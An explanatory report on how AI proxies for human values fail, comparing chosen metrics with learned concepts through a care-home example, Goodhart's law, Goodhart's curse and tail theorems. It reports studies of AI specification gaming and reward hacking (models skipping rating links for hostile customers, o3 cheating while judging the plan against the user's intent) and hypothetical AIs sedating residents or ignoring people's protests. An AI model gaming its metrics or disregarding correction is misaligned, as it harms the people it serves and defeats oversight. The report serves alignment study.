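# When an AI's learned concept of human values drifts, compared with when a chosen metric does

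## Chosen metrics, learned concepts and the values they stand for

In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, a proxy is anything a system optimizes in place of what people want. Some proxies are chosen metrics, which people write or select, such as a programmer's reward or a school's test score. Others are learned concepts, which are internal representations that an AI forms during training and that may come to guide what it pursues. Either kind can diverge from the value it stands for, and researchers disagree about which kind does more damage when that happens.

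The manager of a care home, for example, cares about her residents' wellbeing. She cannot observe it directly, so she infers it from their faces, their appetites and what the night staff tell her. Their wellbeing is the human latent, "latent" being the statistical term for a variable that is inferred and never directly observed. Because she has eighty residents and answers to a board, she also uses a chosen metric, the number of complaints logged per month, and treats a low count as a good result.

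Now suppose the home hands its rotas, meals and medication rounds to an AI system. The manager could instruct the system to keep complaints down. Or she could use a system that, while training on many records of good and bad care, formed its own representation of something people would label "resident well-being". That representation is the learned concept. The label is a guess, since nobody has checked that the representation matches what the manager means by "well-being".

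A divergence is a gap between a proxy's score and the human latent. The proxy's failure region is the set of situations in which it scores high while the latent is low. One easily described part of the complaint count's failure region is a wing full of residents too heavily sedated to complain.

### Goodhart's law

The usual account of how chosen metrics fail goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers generalized his remark into a law that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. Campbell's law, which arguably came first, similarly holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more it is corrupted.

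Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, make the idea more exact. They take a set of possible states, a goal G that gives each state its true value, and a metric M that gives each state a score. In the care home, M is the complaint count with its sign flipped, so fewer complaints means a higher score. A regulator cannot see G, so she keeps only the states in which M reaches some threshold c. Raising c is one way to increase optimization pressure, meaning how widely and how hard a search looks for high scores. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. The paper describes four mechanisms that can cause this.

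Noise alone can produce the regressional effect. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. States with a very high M usually have both a high G and a positive error, so G is lower than M suggests. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, a state that scores 10 has an expected true value of only 5. The wing with the fewest complaints in March is probably a good wing that was also lucky that month. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that every inexact metric has this problem, and the argument known as Goodhart's curse builds on it. In this simple model the problem is mild, because the top-scoring wing still has the highest expected true value.

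Extremal effects are more serious. They arise when the search for high scores pushes the system into states unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between the metric and the value it stands for. The metric may have been a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as the one between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Among ordinary care homes, for example, fewer complaints go with better care, but a home with no complaints all year may have residents who are afraid to speak.

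In the causal case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the metric and the value it stands for. If the manager moves the complaints box into a locked office, the count drops but nobody is better off. This can happen even if she fully understands how complaints relate to care.

The adversarial mechanism involves other agents with their own goals. If staff bonuses are tied to the complaint count, some staff will talk residents out of complaining.

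The federal agency that runs Medicare, for example, scores American nursing homes partly on the percentage of residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, which staff can misuse as chemical restraints. The score feeds into a public star rating and excludes residents diagnosed with schizophrenia. The inspector general of the US health department reviewed 40 inspections for *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (HHS OIG, 2026) and found that some homes had used this exemption by giving residents inappropriate schizophrenia diagnoses. These diagnoses hid the misuse of the drugs, inflated the homes' star ratings and compromised the residents' care.

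The forty inspections establish that the gaming happens and that it hurts people, but not how common it is. A study reported by the trade publication McKnight's gives some reason to doubt that it changed the national totals much. The study found that the share of newly admitted long-stay residents with any of the three exempt diagnoses started at about 2.2% and never passed 2.9% between 2009 and 2018.

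AI systems game metrics in similar ways. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a test that resembles the care home case. A model plays a customer-service agent instructed to end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and others are belligerent. A model that is gaming its rating will omit the link more often for the belligerent ones, so the test measures gaming by the difference between the two omission rates. Across eight settings of this general sort, every frontier model tested (all from 2025) gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. In four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

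*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the fourfold scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, since a good month that was partly luck is hardly the collapse the law describes. The extremal mechanism is probably the most relevant to learned concepts. It does not require anyone to game the metric or tamper with the measurement, so it could affect a concept inside a network as readily as a count.

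### The pointers problem

We have not yet said what the goal G refers to. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about the difficulty of doing so.

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, models a person as an ideal reasoner with a world model, which is a network of variables joined by cause and effect. The person's utility depends on some of these variables, and she acts to maximize its expected value. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that she infers them rather than observing them directly. People care mainly about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people, rather than the light hitting their retinas. They also care about the actual state of these things, not just their own estimate of it. For example, a man whose mother lives in the care home wants her to feel safe at three in the morning, even though he will never find out whether she does. A false reassurance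 from the manager would not give him what he wants.

This makes values difficult to teach, because feedback conveys only people's estimates. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks someone to rank pictures from different possible worlds. The person marks down the worlds in which mass graves appear on the news, but overlooks the worlds in which the killing goes unreported. The AI then learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news. More formally, the person wants u(W) to be high, where W is the true state of the world, but her ranking reflects only the expected value of u(W) given what she saw. An optimizer can raise that expectation by controlling what she sees. Relatives who judge the care home by its weekly photographs are in the same position, because a resident who appears to be smiling may be grimacing.

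A deeper difficulty is that latent variables belong to somebody's model and may match nothing outside it. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do. Trees are an easier case. The pattern recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a radically different world model could pick it out. The hope that this holds more generally is called natural abstractions. Well-being is presumably somewhere between these two cases. The pointers problem is the question of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its mistakes, but if the AI keeps its own model, what the person values may not be defined in it.

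Current language models discuss well-being fluently, which suggests that they don't grossly misunderstand it, but their concept of it could still differ from people's. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and language models produce for abstract concepts. The models produced substantially more verbal associations and substantially fewer properties related to internal states and emotion, and their answers correlated more with one another's than with people's. Since well-being is largely a matter of internal states, the result is at least suggestive of such a difference. However, what models write about a concept may not show how they would apply it, just as two nurses could list quite different associations for "well-being" and still agree about every resident on the ward.

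### The two failures

A chosen metric fails when people pick a proxy for something they value and optimizing it leads to cases where the proxy no longer tracks that value. A learned concept fails when an AI pursues a concept it formed in training that tracked a human value in the training cases but diverges from it in unfamiliar conditions. The table uses four questions to distinguish these failures. It also has a column for the reward model, a separate network that developers train on human judgments and then use to score another model's outputs.

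| | Chosen metric: complaints logged | Reward model: a network trained on relatives' rankings of care plans | Learned concept: the AI's "resident well-being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it? | The manager | People chose the data; training produced the content | Training produced it; nobody picked it |
| Can anyone read it? | Yes, in one sentence | Anyone with access can ask for a score, but the rule behind the scores is hidden | Only indirectly, from behaviour or from the network's internals |
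| What was it fitted to? | The manager's experience that complaints go with poor care | The rankings, on top of whatever the underlying network already held | Whatever feature accounted for the training cases |
| What would reveal its errors? | Checking the count against the residents | Checking its scores against fresh human judgments | Unfamiliar situations, or a reliable way of reading the representation |

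*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) explains why nobody sets a learned concept directly. Developers control the training objective but "cannot directly specify" the objective the trained system acquires. Training selects a system's parameters by the behaviour they produce, so if two internal objectives produce the same behaviour in every training case, a score on that behaviour cannot distinguish them.

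In their toy example, a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns on the lamp. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The same ambiguity could arise in the care home. If the contented residents in the training records were always the quiet ones, a concept of quietness would have fit the records as well as a concept of contentment. The difference would show only with residents who were quiet for some other reason.

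Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, tested how six language models handle requests that raise child-safety concerns. Some requests contained recognizable harm-related cues, while others seemed harmless on the surface. Misaligned responses were more common without the cues, by 80.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 54.0 for GPT-5.4-mini and 48.4 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, all fairly small models. Adding a single harm-associated word reduced the misalignment in most of the models. Whatever these models use as a concept of child safety therefore seems to depend more on harm-related words than on actual harm. The evidence from inside the networks is more tentative, and Misra and colleagues conclude only that the models may rely in part on such associations.

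Reward models fall between chosen metrics and learned concepts, because people choose the base model and training data but not the values that result. A developer builds a reward model on top of an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten that were built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers posed questions with one-word answers and had each reward model score every item in its vocabulary as a response. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" higher, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. More broadly, Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

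They then trained reward models of their own with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma families was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs, the gap largely disappeared, though a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The tests used single words and covered only two dimensions of value, achievement and relationships, so they do not show how much the bias would matter in a judgment about, say, a care plan. But they do show that a reward model's content comes partly from the preference data and partly from the earlier training on text, which nobody designed as a statement of values.

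For the AI trained against it, a reward model is an external score, much like the complaint count. But it is also a network that has learned a concept of good care, which the people who built it can test on examples but cannot read directly.

### Concepts that guide choices

An AI may represent well-being accurately without pursuing it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways the intended objective can enter a system. Training may adjust the system's own objective until it matches the intended one, which they call internalization. Alternatively, the system may only model the intended objective as a fact about its surroundings while it pursues something else.

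*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, draws this distinction more finely. It separates whether an internal state carries information about something, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether the rest of the system could use it in that format, and whether the system does use it. A state can meet the first three conditions and still play no causal role in behaviour. Researchers often argue that a network "has" a concept because a simple linear classifier can recover it from the network's internal activity. That result shows that the concept is present in a usable form. To show that it guides choices, one would want to alter the representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

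In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 whether a plan it had just produced for cheating on a task fitted the user's intention. The model answered "no" ten times out of ten. Because the question came after the plan, the answers do not settle what o3 was representing while it planned, but they suggest that a correct concept of the user's intention was available and did not prevent the cheating.

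A care-home AI might sedate residents because this reduces complaints, even though its learned concept of well-being correctly classes sedated residents as badly off. Here the chosen metric fails, and the accurate concept has no effect on what the system does. The failure lies in the learned concept only if that concept guides the system's actions. In that case, the system would sedate residents because its concept of well-being counts quiet residents as doing well.

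Some researchers think it is worse for a learned concept to fail than a chosen metric, because nobody chose the concept as a stand-in for human values and nobody can see where it will fail. Others think the metric's failure is worse, because a rich concept leaves out less than a metric like a complaint count does, and its losses are more likely to stay small or grow slowly as optimization pressure rises.

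## The view that both are the same failure

Another view is that neither failure is worse, because they are the same failure. Nobody chose the learned concept or can read it, but on this view that doesn't change what happens when an AI searches hard for high scores. The search ends up at options that score higher than they should, whether the care home's manager wrote the scoring rule on a card or a network extracted it from a million care records.

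### Goodhart's curse

The argument begins with ordinary decisions, such as a company estimating the value of thirty projects and funding the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the company should expect disappointment even if none of its estimates is biased. The chosen project is usually worth less than it seemed, because its high estimate was partly luck. If all thirty projects are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by about two standard deviations of the error on average. With only three projects, it is too high by about 0.85.

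The problem is worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives an example with ten options and an unbiased estimate of each one's value. Five options are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100.

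The best-looking of the five good options will usually seem worth about $12. That is about a third of a standard deviation above the true value of a bad option, so each bad option has roughly a 37% chance of getting a higher estimate. The chance that none of the five bad options does is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 10%, so a bad option has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. On average, the best-looking bad option seems worth about $96. With fifty options of each kind, the chance that a good one has the highest estimate is less than one in a billion.

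Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". This moves each estimate toward what one would have expected beforehand, and it moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Suppose the chooser knows that options of this sort are worth −$5 on average, with a standard deviation of $15. She should then lower the $96 estimate to about −$3 and hardly change the $12 estimate, and she will pick a good option. But she needs to know which estimates are noisy. If she wrongly believes that all ten are accurate to within a couple of dollars, she will lower the $96 estimate only to $94 and still pick the bad option. As the Arbital entry points out, a wide enough search will find mistakes in the prior or in the estimates of noise, just as it does in the original estimates.

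Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this effect with Goodhart's law. He supposes that people have true values V, and that an AI learns a utility function U by inferring what people want from evidence about them, a process called value learning. Even if U is right on average, optimizing it tends to lead to outcomes where U is higher than V. This can happen without the AI looking for mistakes, because it searches for very high values of U, and those are unusually likely to occur where U is too high.

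Yudkowsky states the curse directly for a U that the AI learned, rather than extending it from a crude metric. His reasoning does not depend on how U came about, so it would also apply to a complaint count. An AI that compares ten staffing rotas will find only small errors in either proxy. An AI that compares ten billion care plans, including drug regimens that no doctor has tried, will reach cases that the training records barely covered, where the learned concept's estimates are like those with the $100 standard deviation.

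### An AI that treats its values as an estimate

One remedy is to build the AI to treat U as an estimate that it corrects as it learns more. Yudkowsky thinks this is worth doing but solves only part of the problem, because the programmers still have to define what U is an estimate of. He calls this T, for target. The programmers hope that T will coincide with V, but it may not. Learning more about the world brings U closer to T but doesn't bring T any closer to V.

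Suppose the developers of the care home's AI define T as the verdict that residents' relatives would give if they could watch every hour of care. At first the AI predicts these verdicts badly, and some of its plans score well only because it has misjudged the relatives. It stops making those mistakes as it learns more about them. But perhaps many relatives, even after watching every hour, would prefer a mother who is placid and slightly drugged to one who is alert and often angry. In that case, an AI that predicts the verdicts perfectly will drug her, because closing the gap between U and T does not narrow the gap between T and V.

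The AI's uncertainty about T might protect people for a while. In the Arbital entry's example, the programmers define human values by reference to human brains in some particular way. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people do and say as evidence about T, so it takes their warnings seriously. Later it scans a brain in detail and discovers that the best outcome, according to T, is to feed people heroin. It now knows everything about T, so when people shout "stop!", they give it no new information.

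If the programmers made the AI's uncertainty about people's values permanent, so that no evidence could ever resolve it, people's protests would not count as evidence either. An AI cautious enough never to underestimate the gap between its estimate and people's real values might never act. Its programmers would then be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and any case they wrongly judged safe would be another error the search could find.

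An AI that pursues a concept it formed in training may not have even this temporary protection. It does not treat the concept as an estimate of anything, so it could learn a lot about what people want without changing what it pursues. Those who think the two failures are the same can accept this, since a programmed complaint count does not update either. Their view requires that some gap between the proxy and V remains in every case, and that optimization leads to outcomes where the two differ.

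### When harder selection still pays

The gap does not necessarily do serious damage. Yudkowsky admits that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and he credits Scott Garrabrant with a case that poses a problem for it. If the proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normal, as in the example of the lucky wing, the top scorer is still the best choice.

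Suppose an option's score U is its true value V plus an error, where V and the error are independent and normal with mean zero, and their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5 respectively. The option's expected true value is then its score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from V, which is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. An option that scores 4 is worth 3.2 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 6.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. The correlation between score and value approaches zero among the very highest scorers, but the expected value keeps rising.

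The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise. People's heights are light-tailed, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Returns on financial assets are heavy-tailed, and a single day's return can outweigh years of ordinary ones. If V and the error are both normally distributed, an extreme value of either is so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a moderately high value of each. If the error is heavy-tailed and V is not, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error.

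The table compares the normal error with a heavy-tailed one, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal distribution near the middle but has much fatter tails.

| Score U | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
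| 8 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Testing both proxies on options that score around 2 would show almost no difference between them, but at a score of 8, one is still excellent and the other is nearly useless.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It assumes that V and the error are independent and that V has a finite mean. It also assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and that the error's tail is heavier than V's by somewhat more than a linear factor. Under these assumptions, as the selection threshold rises, the expected value of V among the selected options falls back to its average over all options. In the care home, choosing the top-rated plan would be no better than choosing at random from all the plans the AI considered. The paper uses "catastrophic" to mean that the optimization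 is completely wasted, which is a disaster only if a random plan would be one.

They also prove a nearly opposite result. If the error is independent of V and has a light enough tail, and V has no upper limit, then the expected value of V rises without limit as the threshold does. So errors alone don't make a proxy fail, whether a person chose it or an AI learned it.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in a safeguard used when training language models against a reward model. Developers penalize the language model for straying too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. But if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, the trained model can get an enormous average reward with almost no KL divergence. One way is to raise to c/t the total probability of all responses that score above some very high threshold t, which adds roughly c to the average reward.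 If c is 10 and t is a million, the model behaves as it originally did except in about one in 100,000 responses, which gets an extremely high score. As t increases, the penalty shrinks toward zero. This part of the proof does not need the error to be independent of V. But it shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the penalty would grow in actual training.

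To find out whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one small and one medium-sized, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. The medium-sized model's scores were roughly normal for text written by a language model, but its results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, since only the scores can be observed. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of V, hard optimization should do no harm, but experiments on other reward models have found that it does. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors depend on V.

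### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that knowing how good a care plan really is would not help you predict the proxy's error. Kwa and colleagues give a simple case in which the assumption fails. V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a larger spread, and all the others have no error. The proxy is unbiased for every value of V, and none of the errors is heavy-tailed. Yet nearly all the top scorers will be mediocre options with large positive errors, because exceptional options are much rarer. The paper gives the limit of the top scorers' expected value as zero. The correct limit is 1, because their values cluster near the top of the mediocre range, but with either limit, harder selection eventually stops raising the expected value.

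El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a much worse case, in which selecting harder on the proxy drives the expected true value toward minus infinity. The proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, so a routine accuracy check would not reveal anything unusual about the bad options. The errors differ only in their tails, which are thicker for worse options, so as selection gets harder, the top scores increasingly go to terrible options.

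Lighter tails do not always help, either. Majka and El-Mhamdi work out a case where the true value cannot fall below zero and large errors occur mainly where it is close to zero. Because of where those errors occur, selection drives the expected value down to zero, and it does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of ten times the smallest possible error, the expected value is about 0.01 with one setting of the tail and about 0.0001 with a lighter one.

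These examples suggest that a high correlation between a proxy and the thing people care about is not very reassuring. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule: selection can start to backfire once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the true value's. If the correlation is 0.99, that happens at around the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. But in one of their own examples, where the true value is also heavy-tailed, selection starts to backfire only when the selected fraction is as small as one in four million.

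### One gap between intention and behaviour

So far this report has treated the error as a single quantity, which assumes that a badly chosen metric and a badly learned concept belong under one symbol. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that they do. One could object that they are different kinds of mistake, made at different stages, and perhaps should be kept separate.

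Maier and colleagues start with what they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training produces a model that satisfies the objective it was trained on. They think this is almost never true, for three standard reasons. The network may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), it trains on a limited sample that differs from the conditions it will be used in (estimation error), and training stops before it has found the best settings for that sample (optimization error). The objective itself also only approximates what the developers intended. Together, these errors leave a gap between what the developers wanted and what the trained system does. They say the theorems about tails apply to such gaps whichever stage of the process they come from.

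They describe estimation error as "a second source of misspecification", which is the most important step for the comparison. A finite sample of cases specifies the objective only for situations like those in the sample. Records in which contented residents are always quiet do not specify what the AI should do about sedated residents, and neither does the complaint count. The developers would have made the same omission whether they chose the count or the records.

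This seems right about estimation error, but the errors may not all add up this way. A model that stops training early has a large optimization error, yet Maier and colleagues recommend early stopping to limit the damage from Goodhart's law. If they are right, optimization error can protect against the other kinds of error instead of adding to them.

Maier and colleagues also claim that the harmful outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can write V down, nobody can measure the tail of the error in advance or say how much optimization is too much. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimization. But not knowing the tail is not by itself a reason to think it is heavy. Their reason for expecting a heavy tail is that human preferences are complicated, so the proxy leaves many things unconstrained and the gap can grow along any of them. That worry is reasonable,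 but it depends on how much a given proxy leaves out, which might well vary with the proxy's origin.

### How much a proxy would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without relying on tails. Their result covers both hand-written objectives and objectives learned from data. It depends on how many bits of information about the designer's real preferences the objective contains.

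They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward, where the reward depends only on outcomes. An outcome counts as catastrophic, roughly speaking, if it is much worse than the agent doing something random and ineffectual. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must satisfy

bits about the designer's preferences ≥ D / p

Here each outcome has some chance of being achievable by a capable agent, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these chances. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. The formula divides by p because the designer has to specify the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. The proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because the agent probably can't reach any particular one, and the smaller p is, the more it has to identify.

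In a simplified version with only safe and unsafe outcomes, if one outcome in a thousand is safe and the agent should end up safe at least half the time, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is far more than a manager could write as a list of rules. Marklund and colleagues think a realistic coding agent would require far more, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

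They conclude that avoiding catastrophe with such an objective requires limiting the agent's capabilities. They also prove that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimizes it only gently. In their model, the danger comes from an agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect goal with extraordinary competence.

This is a strong argument that being learned does not make an objective safe, but a weaker one that an objective's origin doesn't matter at all. The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. That is badly wrong for concepts such as well-being, since someone who understands why one sedated resident is badly off understands the same about thousands of others. Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that this kind of generalization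 is unlikely to help much, but they rely on another extreme assumption, that an agent can bring about all the outcomes in a group equally easily. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work, although generalizing is what a learned concept might do better than a written rule.

Their model also differs somewhat from a concept inside a trained network. They note that systems with frozen parameters do not explicitly optimize an outcome-based objective when in use, although some people worry that such systems may behave as if they did. The result extends to a learned concept only if that worry is correct.

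### What the origin of a proxy could change

The view that the two failures are the same is therefore right about the mechanism. If an AI optimizes U, what happens to V depends on the errors in U and on how widely the AI searches. Once those are fixed, the source of U makes no difference, but it could affect what the errors are like.

Whether the proxy is a learned concept or a chosen metric could affect the size of its errors. In the example with normally distributed errors, halving their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the expected value of an option that scores 4 from 3.2 to about 3.8. That improvement is useful, but the tails of the error distribution matter more, because they determine whether stronger selection keeps raising the expected value at all.

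The tails of the error may not depend on the proxy's origin. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that they may come mainly from the true value. The care home's rating can't go above five stars, while the harm an AI could do to the residents is almost unlimited. If the rating stays at five stars through a disaster, the error is about as large as the disaster. A learned concept with a bounded score would have the same problem. The tail would then reflect how bad things can get, and replacing one proxy with another would not make it thinner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this discussion somewhat speculative, because their theorems mostly assume that the error is independent of the true value, and here it obviously isn't. The argument also applies only if the proxy gives the disaster a high score.

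That leaves the location of the errors, where a proxy's origin probably has the best chance of making a difference. A proxy can be very wrong about situations that the AI never considers, or scores low anyway, without harming anyone. The complaint count goes wrong in situations that are easy to reach, since sedating a ward takes one prescription. The theorems don't determine whether a learned concept of well-being would go wrong only in strange situations that an AI would have to search very widely to find, or also in ordinary ones, such as whenever a resident is quiet.

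## The view that the learned case is worse

If the damage depends on where a proxy's errors are, it also depends on whether people can find those errors before an AI does. Those who think the learned case is worse doubt that people can. Nobody wrote the learned concept down, so there is no list of what it leaves out. Training has already fitted the concept to the cases people can check, and it may change after the checking ends. The AI also uses the concept both to make plans and to judge their results.

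### An AI that loves human flourishing

These arguments can be applied to a specific plan by Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make "brain-like AGI" safe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, and his version would learn the way the human brain does. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes (2023) asks what would happen if developers made such a system love human flourishing. He says the plan may have little bearing on very different kinds of AI.

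Byrnes starts with a person who comes to love the moon after someone she admires tells her it is wonderful. She spends more time gazing at it, perhaps collects moon-themed cards, and would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Byrnes explains this with a value function, which gives every thought a positive or negative score. A thought's score is roughly a weighted average of the scores of its parts. The idea of a moon poster on the wall appeals to her more than it used to because the moon is one of its parts.

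The developers would do the same to an AI. After enough exposure to human language, it will have some concept of human flourishing, since it needs one to understand people who use the phrase. The developers choose to promote this concept, but its content comes from training. They find the internal activity that corresponds to the concept and give it a very high value, perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The AI then favors plans to the extent that they activate the concept.

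Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this would turn out well. He thinks it plausibly could, because an AI that loved human flourishing would presumably hate to see it disappear, just as the moon lover would try to stop the villain. He only requires a good future to be much better than today's world, and he has no plan for reaching the best possible one.

### No list of omissions

A manager who chooses the complaint count can see from its definition that it ignores residents who cannot speak and those who are afraid to. She can arrange a separate check for each group, for example by asking a pharmacist to count the sedative prescriptions. With a learned concept, she has no definition to examine for such gaps.

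The developers in Byrnes's plan might not know which concept they had found. One way to look for "human flourishing" is to record the AI's internal activity whenever a character in a video says those words. But the activity might represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. An AI that valued the wrong concept might want people to keep repeating the phrase. Byrnes proposes checking when the activity occurs and what it connects to before anyone relies on it.

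However, people who can read a metric may still fail to foresee how it will go wrong. For example, the schizophrenia exemption that some nursing homes abused was written into Medicare's rules. More capable optimizers will find more such gaps. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes argues that there is no principled difference between a clever solution the designer would not have thought of and a loophole in the specification. An AI that can find such solutions is therefore likely to find unexpected loopholes too, even in a metric that fits in one sentence.

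The written metric seems easier to repair. An inspector who discovers the false diagnoses can see which rule made them worthwhile and propose a change to it. Developers who discover that their AI counts sedated residents as content can retrain it on more examples, but they still will not know what else is wrong with the concept. The metric is also harder to confuse with what it is meant to measure. Nobody mistakes a number of complaints for well-being, but a manager who sees an internal representation labelled "resident well-being" may assume the label is accurate.

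### Passing every test

Conflicts between a crude metric and human judgment tend to show up early. In her first month, the manager will probably come across a miserable wing that has logged no complaints. Training on the records removes most such conflicts from a learned concept. Those that remain are mostly in cases the records do not cover, and a test built from similar records will not cover them either.

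Suppose the AI's concept leads it to judge one situation in a thousand differently from the manager. If she tests the AI on 200 situations chosen at random, she has about an 82% chance of finding no disagreement. If the AI then compares a million care plans of the same sort, it will misjudge about a thousand of them, and the ones it overrates will tend to rise to the top of its list. If it misjudges only treatments that nobody has invented yet, she could test it on any number of ordinary cases without finding the error.

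Some wrong concepts will agree with the right one wherever people check, because they are concepts of how things look. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suspects that an AI would learn to value coming across as honest more easily than it would learn to value honesty. How the AI comes across immediately affects how people react, so it is useful for prediction. In the care home, "seems well to visitors" would match "is well" in every case that a visitor could check. The same difficulty was part of why his 2023 plan targeted "human flourishing" rather than "I am being helpful". To find the second concept, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, which they could not tell from its actions.

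Passing a varied set of tests is still evidence that a learned concept is a good one, and a proxy that is wrong once in a thousand cases is better, on the same cases, than one that is wrong once in ten. If the manager prefers the complaint count because its errors are easy to see, she accepts many more errors to make failures easier to notice. That could be the better choice if the learned concept's clean test record would persuade her to let the AI treat more residents, with newer drugs and less supervision. But it is hard to see what she gains if she would supervise the AI just as closely either way.

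### A concept that moves

The complaint count will keep the same definition, but the content of a concept in a network that goes on learning may change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, argues that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model and do not suit one that keeps changing. Byrnes asks whether developers would have to keep pausing such an AI to reanalyse its "ever-shifting world-model", and whether those who did so would lose out to a more careless firm.

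He expects the features in the AI's concept of flourishing to separate, because the concept is a set of associations rather than a definition. Features that occur together in familiar situations can stop doing so when the AI learns something new or considers a new kind of plan. Suppose, to simplify, that its concept of well-being is the average of five features, each scored from 0 to 1: eating, sleeping, freedom from pain, smiling and time with friends. Residents who do well on one usually do well on the others, so a good afternoon might score 0.7 on all five. Suppose a new drug then raises the first four to 1 but leaves people too dazed for company, so that time with friends falls to 0. The average is 0.8, and the AI prefers the drug to the good afternoon. No resident in the training records had that combination of scores, so nothing in training would have corrected the preference.

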